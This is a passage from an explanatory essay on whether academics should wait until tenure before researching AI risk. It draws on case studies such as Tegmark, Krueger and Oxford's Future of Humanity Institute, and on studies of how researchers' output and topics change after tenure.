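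Tegmark worked on his real interest before tenure instead of waiting, and controlled how much of that work people noticed. By 2003 he therefore had years of practice at it and no need to rediscover it. In the earlier calculation, an assistant professor who quietly spends a third of the six years on AI risk gains two years of work over one who waits, assuming this doesn't reduce the chance of tenure. To be better than working on it openly, this strategy needs to raise the chance of tenure by only about 13 points, because it gives up four years of work instead of six. Nautilus reports that Tegmark advises young scientists to spend time on both mainstream questions and those at the boundaries of their field.

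Tegmark's speculative work was also only partly secret. He published it under his own name in journals that his colleagues read, which is what the senior professor complained about. He seems to have given people a respectable body of work to judge him by and let them overlook the rest. We can't tell whether this saved his career, because we don't know what would have happened if he had been open about the speculative work, and young physicists who failed with the same strategy are less likely to have written books about it.

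His method would suit some kinds of AI risk research better than others. A theorist can work on a proof in the evenings, but an experimenter who needs a large computing budget has to tell somebody what it is for. Public warnings can't be hidden unless the speaker can keep two audiences apart. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Scientific American that he managed this by doing public outreach in South Korea, where he is a celebrity, and none in the United States. That would be difficult for someone trying to influence American AI policy.

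### Sagan and the scientists who talk to the public

Some scientists believe that the more famous a colleague is, the worse that colleague's research tends to be, a belief critics call the "Sagan effect". Harvard denied Carl Sagan tenure, and the National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him in the 1990s. Science Friday's *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the 'Celebrity Scientist'* connects both setbacks to his fame. Yet he averaged about one scientific paper a month over his career. Harvard's decision is also a weaker example of the effect than it looks, because it came more than a decade before *Cosmos*, the 1980 television series that made him a household name.

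The advice to postpone public engagement depends on the claims that popularisers are worse scientists and that institutions punish them. Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, tested both at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. They matched the outreach that 3,659 scientists declared in their annual reports for 2004 to 2006 with reliable records of their publications.

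The evidence went against the first claim. Scientists who had done any popularisation published 2.38 papers a year, against an average of 2.28. They also had a higher h-index per year of career. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) This held in every broad field, although the differences in engineering and chemistry could have been due to chance. Scientists who appeared in the press had an h-index per year of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the others. Those who helped at open days did no better than anyone else, which suggests that journalists seek out people who are already successful. Scientific American describes a second study, covering 13 countries, in which scientists who wrote for the public also published more academic work and worked slightly longer hours.

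Jensen and colleagues then looked at 586 candidates for promotion to senior posts, of whom 179 succeeded. Popularisers did slightly better than others with similar age, sex, field and citation record, but the difference was only marginally significant and came mainly from the life sciences. In Earth sciences and astrophysics, Sagan's area, the estimate was negative and too imprecise to mean much. Citations and age mattered far more than popularising. The CNRS seems to have given outreach very little attention of any kind, since its form left candidates nine lines to describe twenty years of it.

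This is good evidence against the Sagan effect, but not against waiting for tenure. CNRS researchers normally have permanent posts long before they compete for these promotions, which people of about 47 were most likely to get. The study therefore compares people who already have the security that a junior American academic lacks. It also counts ordinary outreach, such as school visits and newspaper interviews, which is different from telling colleagues that their research may be dangerous.

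Senior researchers speak to the public more than junior ones, as we would expect if many people followed the advice. In the CNRS data, 44 percent of scientists in the lowest grade did some popularisation, compared with 57 percent in the highest. A British survey that Jensen and colleagues cite found a far wider gap, and some of its younger researchers said they were concentrating on publishing to advance their careers. *Scientists Popularizing Science*, a study of TED talks, found that 73 percent of the academic speakers were full professors. Senior researchers get more invitations to speak, as well as being safer, so these figures can't show how many junior researchers are holding back.

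Reports from individuals are mixed. In *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, interviewees saw little reward for outreach, especially in tenure decisions. Scientific American contacted 190 prominent communicators and heard back from 81, many of whom said outreach had helped their careers. But one scientist, using a false name, said grant reviewers had objected to "overexposed" work. That scientist stopped talking to the press. By contrast, the biologist Jaap de Roode heard at a midterm review at Emory University that outreach was good for both him and the university. None of these people could be sure what reviewers would have decided had they done more or less outreach, and the Scientific American survey left out anyone who had quit before becoming prominent.

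Even if waiting is wise for each junior academic, it may be bad for everyone else. Scientific American points out that the rule keeps women and minorities out of public debate, because they are scarcer in the senior ranks. Caplan (2025) argues in *How stupid has science been?* that the American scientific community disparaged its public communicators, and that the public has been reluctant to defend scientists against political attack as a result.

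Much research on AI risk also crosses disciplines, drawing on machine learning, philosophy and public policy. Explicit advice to postpone interdisciplinary work seems harder to find than advice about popular books, but the incentives also favour waiting. In a planning document that Jensen and colleagues quote, the CNRS admitted that its evaluations did not adequately recognise such work and that researchers were therefore reluctant to do it. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner compared the papers of almost 30,000 established biomedical researchers, each over time, and found that specialising brought more citations. If that remains true late in a career, a professor who waits for tenure before branching out will no longer be risking the job, but may still get fewer citations.

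## The case for starting before tenure or working without it

Many people who worry about AI risk reject the advice to wait for tenure. Some take a faculty job and work on the subject from the first day. Others avoid the tenure track because they think its protection comes too late to be worth pursuing.

### Krueger's reasons for choosing a university

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, explained in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) why he had accepted a faculty post at the University of Cambridge. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.) He had been choosing between universities and AI companies, and assumed he would work on AI risk straight away at either.

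Krueger chose academia partly because he disliked coding and having a boss, and had more ideas than he could pursue alone. He also estimated that an academic can train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone at a company, and that the gap would widen as those researchers trained others. If all ten became professors and did the same, the next round would produce 100 researchers, compared with 9 from the company route. Few doctoral students become professors, but if 15 percent do and the rest train people at the company rate, the next round still produces about 40. That is a large advantage, although it depends on Krueger's rough guesses. He had seven doctoral students at Cambridge when he gave the interview excerpted in *david krueger on ai alignment in academia and coordination*.

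Krueger also thought that professors were better placed to speak out. A faculty post at a leading university carries more status than a research job at a company, and many academics are suspicious of people who work for big technology firms. The firms don't support many kinds of outspoken advocacy, and he didn't expect them to back regulation that threatened their main business. This mattered to him because he doubted that technical research would ever make advanced AI safe enough. In the interview he said people would therefore need to agree not to build or release certain systems, which would take the support of many academics who weren't yet convinced. One commenter on his post disagreed with much of it but found this the most persuasive argument for academia.

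Krueger counted job security as another advantage, since tenure is much safer than a job at a technology company. This was only partly true at Cambridge, because Britain no longer gives new appointees tenure in the American sense. He is now a professor at the University of Montreal, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, and Canada has kept tenure.

Krueger thought the choice depended largely on "timelines", estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. He thought academia was clearly better for anyone who expected this to take more than five to ten years, and agreed that the figure was more like 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a PhD. Five to ten years from 2021 is 2026 to 2031. He was also pessimistic about anyone's chances if such AI arrived sooner, so he preferred to prepare for the case where there was time to make a difference.

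Other participants were less convinced. One thought that good research enlarges a field more than mentoring does, because it gives newcomers more questions to work on. The same person thought early research matters more than later research, which favours companies if people work faster there. Another worried that in subfields where nearly all the important work needs large models, a professor might contribute only by training students who then leave for companies. Krueger replied that academics could collaborate with companies or press governments for money, and that he expected more from experiments on small, simplified problems than most people did. His advice also assumed a fairly prestigious job, and he would have reconsidered if no university in roughly the world's top 100 had wanted him.

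### Publishing unfashionable work

In September 2022, a year and a half after *AI x-risk reduction*, Krueger posted an update in which he still defended academia. He doubted that companies' computing power was as big an advantage as people assumed, because he had the impression that large models were awkward to work with at companies too. Someone familiar with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replied that this was mostly false there, though retraining a large model was certainly expensive.

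The update also discussed where to publish. Much writing about AI risk appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, online forums that don't use academic peer review. Krueger thought that fashion and personality had too much influence on which ideas did well there, because the forums lacked agreed standards of rigour. He argued that researchers could bring work from outside the respectable range of academic opinion into academia if they approached it with enough technical rigour. He thought this rigour made the work much more valuable, because other machine learning researchers could build on it and it was easier to tell whether anyone was making progress.

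A researcher in the discussion strongly agreed. People had often told them that a certain subject was impossible to publish on, and those people were rarely right. The researcher said that an unfamiliar idea took more effort to explain and justify, but reviewers respected novel work when it was done well.

This is encouraging for junior academics, though it comes from people who succeeded in publishing. It also fits some kinds of AI risk research better than others. Krueger counted both formal definitions with proofs and carefully described experiments as rigour. A philosophical argument about how future systems might behave contains neither. The researcher who agreed with him also thought that computer science was too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work, and another participant suspected that the demand for rigour was the cause. Nobody can see the progress a field misses by being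 strict, even when the progress it makes that way is clear.

Getting a paper published is also easier than getting colleagues to approve of it, as Tegmark found with his speculative papers.

### The case against the tenure track

In an online discussion among effective altruists about how to approach a PhD, an MIT doctoral student who works on catastrophic biological risks argued against the academic route. The student claimed that academics can do almost nothing directly useful until they have tenure, and described academia as a 10-to-15-year gamble, counting a doctorate, one or more postdocs and about five years as a junior professor. That is a little shorter than the 12 to 20 years estimated earlier for getting from the start of a PhD to tenure.

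Talent alone doesn't determine who gets a faculty job. Based on experience in top laboratories at Harvard and MIT, the student guessed that for each person who gets one, about five others are at least as good. They miss out because a risky project happened not to work, or because they were worse at selling their research.

The student was even more worried about what years of competition do to people's judgement. Researchers who need papers in famous journals come to believe that whatever those journals will accept is what the world needs. The student had seen people say that one project was more useful than another and then put far more work into the less useful one, which was very publishable. In machine learning, someone who wants to make AI safer may spend years making it more capable. The student admitted having done something similar. Their most successful paper had served almost entirely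 to speed up biotechnology, and they still weren't sure they had been right to write it.

If the student is correct, people who plan to wait can't rely on their own good intentions. The earlier calculation of the benefits of waiting counted all thirty years after tenure at full value. If six years of chasing publications leave a professor unable to tell useful work from publishable work, those thirty years are worth much less.

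The student thought there were quicker ways to get what professors provide. Most people capable of winning tenure could write three excellent books in the time a PhD and a postdoc take, and might become credible spokespeople sooner that way. A movement that wants sympathetic professors could also try to persuade existing ones, and the student knew of doctoral students who had changed their supervisors' research goals. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone with experience of a German doctoral programme in technical AI safety, adds that most papers have no effect on the world, though each takes months or a year to write.

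### The replies

A doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley replied that incentives are bad everywhere. At one trading firm the student knew of, each group's pay depended on its profits and on how risky its strategies looked in isolation. Groups swapped strategies so that each looked safer and collected higher pay, while the firm's overall position stayed the same. By comparison, a PhD gives students three to five years in which they are hard to fire, and some supervisors let them work on almost anything. To graduate, students have to convince a few experts, whom they help choose, that the result was worth a doctorate. Some of the freedom people associate with tenure is therefore available at the start of an academic career, though it disappears when the student needs a job.

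Another reply concerned computer science, where most tenure-track professors at leading universities do get tenure. A typical junior professor could therefore spend part of their research time on a badly received subject and still succeed, although they couldn't work on something that nobody in the department or elsewhere cared about. Tegmark divided his time similarly. The respondent also said that teaching and administration, which tenure doesn't remove, were the main obstacles to getting things done.

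The MIT student accepted that tenure might be easier to get in computing, perhaps because companies compete for the same people. But the student asked for an example of a recently appointed professor who had pursued an unpopular agenda and still won tenure, and could think mostly of people whose careers were already established. The reply gave success rates but no example. High success rates don't show that pursuing an unpopular agenda before tenure is safe, because they mostly describe people who worked on ordinary subjects. Another reader pointed out that a professor who strays too far from what the field rewards may be one of the few who fail.

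A reader who worked on biological risks argued that academia is the best place for problems that take 10 to 20 years. Much of the technology that helped against COVID-19, including genetic sequencing and mRNA vaccines, came from academic research. The MIT student replied that many people already compete to do anything publishable in a famous journal, so the most neglected projects are probably elsewhere. Both could be right. Universities produced the vaccine technology because it was good biology as well as useful, and research on AI risk is less likely to meet both standards when the field doubts the risk exists.

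The MIT student preferred to find a donor who cares about the same problem and ask for money to start work. The Berkeley student helped a fund assess such applications, and thought these donors were much better than universities at choosing important problems but worse at judging how well people were working on them. An academic supervisor spends at least ten times as long on each person as the fund did. The fund saw only the final write-up, and if a project had failed, it was very hard to tell whether the idea had been unlucky or the researcher had bungled it. University deans have the same difficulty, so an independent researcher on annual grants may feel pressure from the donor to choose safe work, much as they would from a tenure committee.

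### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford shows how far long-horizon work can get without tenure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, and it lasted 19 years.

Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), reports that FHI gave researchers contracts of two or three years and deliberately offered extensions to only about 30 percent of them. Firing people was practically impossible within the university, so short contracts allowed the institute to take a chance on someone unusual and let them go if it didn't work out. In return, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, staff had no duty to teach and came under less and less pressure to publish in journals. Bostrom tried to protect them from all other distractions.

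Manso's model predicts that short contracts discourage exploration, but it also predicts that people who enjoy the new work need less protection. Sandberg believes FHI's short contracts filtered out careerists and kept those who loved the subject. FHI also judged people by their ideas, so a researcher with an odd but interesting idea had less reason to fear the end of a contract than an assistant professor has to fear a tenure committee. But most people left after one contract, so continuity depended on the few who stayed.

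At first, FHI couldn't study whatever it liked. As its funding became larger and less restricted, its researchers gained more freedom.

| Period | Main funding | Effect on the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | £1.3 million from Martin's school at Oxford, plus project grants | Three salaried researchers besides the director, who did some less relevant work to pay the bills |
| 2012–2016 | £1.2 million more from the Martin school, and £0.9 million from the reinsurer Amlin | More work on future technology, alongside research on risk models in insurance |
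| 2017–2018 | £1.6 million and then £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy | Expansion to about 40 staff, with wide freedom to choose topics |

FHI's early project grants included European money for research on human enhancement. Its staff wrote the papers they had promised and spent the rest of their time on the questions they cared about. FHI published 40 journal papers in its first 20 months or so, which suggests that its staff felt much the same pressure to publish as other academics.

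The work on AI risk took years to develop. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when few academics took the subject seriously, and started a programme on AI governance in 2017. According to Ough, FHI researchers were among the first to do experimental as well as theoretical work on making AI systems behave as intended. One of them, Jan Leike, later helped create the method of training language models from human feedback.

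Donor money couldn't keep FHI open after the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped cooperating. The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and researchers left as their contracts ended. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg reports that much of the £13.3 million was still unspent, partly because of the freeze and partly because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring.

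FHI's staff blamed bureaucracy, and they had some reason to. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had approved it. But Ough also found former colleagues who considered FHI needlessly difficult. FHI annoyed the university with many small breaches of the rules, and Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. The faculty's philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

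The institute also depended heavily on its director. In January 2023 a 1996 email came to light in which Bostrom had called black people less intelligent than white people. He apologised, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. During the suspension he couldn't contact his staff, and the university wouldn't discuss the institute's future with anyone else. In August the university concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave a lack of capacity to manage FHI as its reason for the closure, and denied that the email had played any part.

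Tenure protects people's posts, not the centres where they work, so it would not have saved the institute. It could have kept several of the researchers at Oxford and let them continue the same work in their own departments. Without it they had to find new employers, and many did. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, now works on AI governance elsewhere in Oxford. The governance programme had already left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By the time the institute closed, interest in the subject had grown enough that the researchers had places to go. Ten years earlier, a closure would probably have ended much of the work.

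The Global Priorities Institute, founded at Oxford in 2018, was more conventional than FHI. It published in mainstream philosophy and economics journals, including work on how to design AI systems that allow people to shut them down. It also had a better relationship with the faculty to which both institutes belonged, but it closed in July 2025, not long after FHI. Its second director had a safer arrangement than FHI's researchers did. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt describes taking leave from the University of Toronto to run it, with a post there to return to.

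### Non-profits

Many AI safety researchers now work at independent non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. These organisations don't have a faculty that can freeze their hiring, and they can pay people without waiting for a university to process a grant. Transformer reports that these non-profits give researchers much of the freedom of a university and work considerably faster.

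They depend on a small group of donors instead. American federal agencies have shown little interest in this research, so most of the money comes from people and foundations already worried about AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which used to fund FHI. Since January 2024 it has given more than $205 million to groups preparing for advanced AI, some of them at universities. (Transformer gets most of its funding from the same source.) If such a donor changed its priorities, several organisations could lose funding at the same time, and their staff would have no tenure to fall back on.

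This funding also changes which opinions are risky. A researcher who shares donors' belief that AI might kill everyone has nothing to fear from them, but one who concludes that the danger is exaggerated, or that a favourite line of research is useless, may have more trouble. Transformer describes a small community whose members fund, employ and sometimes date one another, and quotes a paper warning that researchers in such a community may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour in AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, partly to the preferences of grantmakers and leaders of the AI company Anthropic. He says this openly, so dissent is clearly possible, but it is probably harder for a junior researcher whose next grant depends on the same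 people.

Non-profits seem better suited to urgent research than to slow research. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. One exception is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that did some of the earliest work on AI risk. It is about 25 years old and has outlived FHI. A non-profit can support research on a question for decades if its donors are patient, but donors who expect transformative AI within a few years have little reason to wait that long.

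### Academics who left secure posts

Some academics have left established university careers for AI companies or safety organisations. The mathematician Daniel Murfet worked at the University of Melbourne on subjects including algebraic geometry and, more recently, the mathematical theory of how systems learn. In the short profile *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, Murfet reports leaving academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. Murfet doesn't say there whether the Melbourne post was permanent or give a reason for leaving it. The move fits a pattern of theorists leaving universities, even though tenure suits their kind of work best.

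Jacob Tsimerman's departure is more striking because few people could have been better placed to pursue an unfashionable question at a university for as long as they liked. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported in 2026 that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI, a week after winning the Fields Medal. Tsimerman called AI safety the most important issue of our time.

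Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who works on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, is leaving a tenured post at the University of Illinois for Anthropic, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). A reader added that another philosopher, Lisa Miracchi Titus, had left one at the University of Denver for Meta. Neither account mentions safety as the motive, so these cases show only that tenure isn't enough to keep people whose expertise AI companies want.

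Researchers who join companies give up some freedom to speak. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. The employee also said that claims about the dangers of AI had to meet a much higher standard than claims about its benefits. Krueger had cited this kind of control as a reason for choosing a university. A researcher who wants to study the newest models may accept it in exchange for access, but joining a company is a poor choice for someone whose main aim is to warn the public.

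The departures also weaken the argument that waiting for tenure lets a supervisor promise to stay until students finish, since even a tenured supervisor may want to leave. In another online discussion, a defender of PhDs complained that many academics willing to supervise students in AI safety were "evaporating into industry positions". Taking leave can make the move easier for the professor, if not for the students. Levinstein was on leave at Anthropic before deciding to resign from Illinois, and so could try the new job before giving up the old one.

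## Whether professors change direction once they have tenure

The advice to put off AI risk research until tenure assumes that professors will use their new freedom, and that a change of subject in mid-career can still produce good work. No study seems to test either assumption for AI risk in particular, but several large studies have compared what academics publish before and after tenure, or followed how researchers fare when they move away from their earlier work.

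### What professors publish after tenure

Tripodi and colleagues searched the records of about 314,000 American academics for people whose title changed from assistant to associate professor from one year to the next, which usually means tenure. They kept those promoted between 2012 and 2015 so that they could compare the five years before tenure with the five years after. This left 12,611 people in 15 disciplines, including computer science, mathematics and political science, which all contribute to research on AI risk. The sample leaves out philosophers because careers in the humanities depend more on books.

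A paper counted as a hit if it was in the top 5 percent by citations for its subfield and year. Hits made up a smaller share of professors' papers after tenure than before, and the number of hits per year generally fell too. Professors tended to publish their most cited paper of the eleven years while on the tenure track. Among comparable researchers outside the tenure system, the most cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence.

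To identify each professor's topics, Tripodi and colleagues linked any two of the professor's papers that cited a source in common, then used an algorithm to sort the papers into clusters, one per topic. About two-thirds of professors published on at least one new topic in the five years after tenure. About a third dropped at least one old topic, but almost nobody dropped all of them.

So a professor who takes up AI risk after tenure will probably add it to an existing research programme. The earlier calculation, which assumed thirty full years on the subject for the professor who waits, therefore looks optimistic. If that professor spends half their research time on AI risk over those years, the total is equivalent to 15 full years. Someone who starts at once, has a 60 percent chance of tenure and works on nothing else can expect 6 + 0.6 × 30 = 24 years. Waiting would then produce less work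 on AI risk even if it guaranteed tenure. This comparison probably overstates the early starter's total, since they would probably pick up other topics as well, but people do seem to keep working on whatever they did before tenure.

The findings are more encouraging about computer science. Average output fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. In the other ten disciplines, including computer science, it held steady, and most professors published more per year after tenure than before. The additional papers were on new topics, since the number of papers on old topics fell in every discipline. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic, papers on it were more likely to be hits than the papers they still wrote on their old topics. Both were less likely to be hits than the papers they had written on the old topics before tenure.

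A new topic in this sense may be a small change, such as a familiar method applied to different data or a project that a doctoral student brought. Many of these professors would presumably have taken up a new topic even without tenure. The topic analysis also covers only the 8,963 people who published at least five papers before tenure and five after. It would probably exclude a theorist who spent the five years after tenure on a single hard problem, and any project that took ten years to produce a paper.

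### Whether tenure causes the change

Tripodi and colleagues also asked whether professors' work became more unusual relative to science as a whole. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they checked whether other papers cited the two together less often than chance would predict. They counted a paper as novel if this was true of at least about a tenth of its pairs.

Professors' papers were slightly more likely to be novel after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues compared each professor's papers from before and after tenure and found that the later ones were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel, adjusting for differences between subfields. When they adjusted for differences between journals instead, the gap was 0.7 points. Both differences are statistically significant, but a department would hardly notice either.

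The timing is also evidence against tenure causing the rise in novelty. Publication rates change abruptly around the tenure decision, whether it comes six or fourteen years after the PhD, but novelty rises gradually with no obvious break. If professors had been holding back unusual ideas until they had tenure, we would expect novelty to jump, perhaps after a year or two for the papers to appear.

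Tripodi and colleagues say that their results are correlations. They compared tenured professors with similar people who had moved to Europe, worked for the American government, or held university jobs that couldn't lead to tenure. None of these groups showed the same abrupt change around the equivalent year. But those comparisons looked at how much people published, so they are evidence that tenure affects output and provide little evidence about whether it affects novelty.

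The main sample also contains only people who got tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues leave those who didn't to future research. An assistant professor who explored AI risk early and lost the job over it would therefore be missing from the data. This means the study can't show how dangerous early exploration is, which matters a good deal for the advice to wait. The sample may also overstate how often assistant professors produce hits, since committees tend to promote people who have just had some.

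Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), published by the business school where several of the researchers work, slightly overstates the results. It reports that professors "almost always" published their most novel paper after tenure, but the study found only that they did so more often than chance would predict. Tripodi told Kellogg Insight that organisations that want innovation should provide "a certain degree of security". That may well be right, but Manso's model and the Howard Hughes study support it better than a gradual rise in unusual citations does.

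### Why unusual citations don't measure unpopularity

A journal pairing can be rare without anyone disliking it. Tripodi and colleagues checked their results with a second measure of novelty, which shows the difficulty clearly because the formula is so simple. For two publications *i* and *j*, such as a machine learning conference and a philosophy journal, it defines

commonness = (*N*ᵢⱼ × *N*) / (*N*ᵢ × *N*ⱼ)

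where *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of times papers in a given subfield and year cite the two together, *N* is the total number of pairs in those papers' reference lists, and *N*ᵢ and *N*ⱼ are the numbers of pairs that include each one.

Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 10,000 include the conference and 2,000 include the philosophy journal. If authors combined their sources at random, the two would appear together 20 times. If they actually appear together five times, the pair's commonness is 5/20, or 0.25, and a paper that cites both has an unusual pair. A paper's score is the 10th percentile of commonness among its pairs. The tenth of papers with the lowest scores in their subfield and year count as novel.

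A paper's conclusions don't affect this calculation. One paper might argue that advanced AI systems will probably deceive the people who train them, and another that this fear is baseless. If both cite the same machine learning conferences, they get the same score and look conventional. A paper that uses machine learning to improve bus timetables might cite transport journals and look far more novel, though nobody would object to it.

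A paper on AI risk that draws on philosophy or nuclear strategy could count as novel at first. Once a few dozen researchers had copied the combination, it would no longer be rare, even if everyone else in machine learning still thought the subject was silly. The second measure also counts only sources from journals and conferences, so citing the Alignment Forum doesn't affect a paper's score, even if reviewers object to it.

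Publication databases leave out some unpopular work, including rejected papers, projects that people abandoned because nobody would fund them, and public acts such as signing an open letter or testifying to a legislature. A study of unpopularity would need other evidence, such as referees' reports, rejected grant applications or colleagues' opinions of each topic. Without it, we can't tell from the rise in novelty after tenure whether professors become bolder about unwelcome ideas or avoid them as carefully as before.

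### Economists after tenure

Economists are among the groups that publish less after tenure, and Brogaard and colleagues followed them for longer. They collected career data on everyone who had worked in a top-50 American economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014. Their main analysis covers 980 people they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after. They divided credit for each paper equally among its authors and called a paper a "home run" if it was among the most cited 10 percent of papers published that year.

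Both the number of papers and the number of home runs peaked around tenure and then fell.

| | Change in the two years after tenure | Further change over the next eight years |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | about −30% | about −15% |
| Home runs (top 10 percent by citations) | about −30% | about −35% |
| Top 5 percent by citations | −29% | −32% |

Ten years after tenure, the average economist was producing highly cited papers at less than half the peak rate. The chance that a given paper would be highly cited fell from 20 to 15 percent. The number of papers in the bottom 10 percent by citations rose by 35 percent between the second and tenth years after tenure.

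Brogaard and colleagues put little weight on the decline in the first two years after tenure. Universities tend to grant tenure to people who have just done unusually well, so some decline is likely whatever they do next. The slower decline afterwards is harder to explain this way. Age alone doesn't explain it either, since output peaked around tenure whether people got it after five, six or seven years. The pattern was the same for economists who started at the ten most prestigious departments and for those who had tenure by 1994, whose papers had at least ten years to attract citations.

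Committee work probably explains some of the change after tenure. But busy people who could tell their good ideas from their bad ones would presumably drop the bad ones first, and the economists published more weak papers. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks once they have tenure.

The same figures could mean the opposite. Brogaard and colleagues observe that trying something innovative and failing "looks a lot like shirking", and this is true of publication records too. Suppose an economist writes ten papers on safe subjects, and two become home runs. After tenure, the economist switches to bolder ideas that succeed half as often, and writes ten papers with one home run. A colleague who stays with safe subjects but takes less care over them might have exactly the same record. Both records would show fewer successes and more papers that nobody cites, so you couldn't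 tell from the citation counts which economist was taking risks.

Still, bold research should produce some great successes to make up for its failures. The Hughes biologists published more failures than expected, but also far more papers in the top 1 percent. The tenured economists had more failures and fewer successes, including in the top 5 percent, so if they were taking more risks, those risks weren't producing more highly cited papers. A few may still have been attempting very unlikely discoveries, because a discovery that only one economist in a thousand ever makes would be easy to miss among 980 people. A less critical reading of the decline comes from Cater, Lew and Pivato's theory of tenure, in which universities find it worthwhile to let research effort fall over a career and so accept lower output.

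Home runs fell less at private universities, which have more freedom over pay, than at public ones (25 percent and then 32 percent, compared with 43 percent and then 44 percent). Brogaard and colleagues treat this difference as weak evidence that better contracts could help. The difference also fits Manso's argument that security needs to come with rewards for later success.

They also tested directly whether tenure leads economists to branch out. For each paper, they checked whether the author had a new co-author, was publishing in a journal that was new to them, or had entered a new area, such as labour economics after a career in finance. Tenure made no detectable difference to any of these once they compared each economist with their own earlier record. This is consistent with the finding that two-thirds of professors start a new topic, because they may do so just as often before tenure.

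The database covered 51 leading economics and finance journals, so the test could detect a move from one part of economics to another but not a move out of economics. This matters for AI risk because an economist who won tenure and began publishing on AI in computer science conferences or policy journals would simply appear to be publishing less.

### The cost of moving far from earlier work

A tenured professor who does change subject may find that the new work has less influence. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers have, an effect they call the "pivot penalty". Their study was first released in 2021 as *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* and published in 2025. Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang co-wrote both this study and the one by Tripodi and colleagues.

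The two findings are consistent if most professors who take up new topics after tenure choose ones close to their old work. Moving to a nearby topic lets them escape the diminishing returns of the old one without giving up much expertise. For a professor of machine learning, detecting deception in language models is a fairly close topic, because the models, the methods and many of the conferences are the same. AI risk would be much further from a chemist's existing work.

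An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes expert evaluations of research, praised the pivot study's data and broad scope but was concerned that it explored the benefits of pivoting too little, that the rewards might just take longer to arrive, and that it measured distance by journals instead of fields. The point about timing has some support. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) cites research suggesting that people who change direction, or have no clear disciplinary identity, often have more impact in the long run but have to wait for recognition. That delay matters less once a professor has tenure.

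Moving early, before there is any expertise to lose, does not seem to avoid the penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds it already present when people apply to doctoral programmes outside the discipline they trained in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to publish exceptional work. There was suggestive evidence that a reference from somebody who published in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. If something similar holds later in a career, a professor moving into AI risk would do well to start with a collaborator who already works on it.

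The pivot penalty weakens the case for waiting mainly for people who already know the subject. The assistant professor in the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of tenure when starting on AI risk at once. Without the penalty, if both options lead to full-time work on AI risk after tenure, waiting has to raise that chance by 20 points to break even. If the professor already knows the subject from a doctorate, but would lose touch with it by waiting and need the equivalent of two years' work to relearn it, waiting has to raise the chance by about 26 points. If the professor trained in something else, starting at once would also take two years' work to learn the subject, and the figure falls to about 19.

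Whether professors change direction also depends on what the rest of their field is doing. Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 researchers who had published in leading machine learning venues in the decade before 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet did so well at recognising images that much of the field turned to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Afterwards, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but with less impact. Those who moved further from it gained impact, even when they moved a long way. Most moved only moderately, perhaps because larger changes would have reduced their output.

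The people who had been most successful under the old methods, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly. That is a problem for a plan that depends on first becoming successful at conventional machine learning. A professor who has spent six years building a reputation in one kind of research still has a good reason to keep doing it after getting tenure.

Switching to deep learning worked out well for professors because the main conferences shifted to it too, and because a new one, the International Conference on Learning Representations, was devoted to it from 2013. Someone who took up AI risk while the leading conferences ignored it would have had no such help. As more of them accept this research, an established professor loses less by switching to it, but the subject also becomes less unpopular, so the professor needs tenure less. Bao and colleagues add that funding agencies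 usually change more slowly than conferences. A professor who switched might therefore find it easy to publish on AI risk for some years before it became easy to get a grant.

### Age and disruptive research

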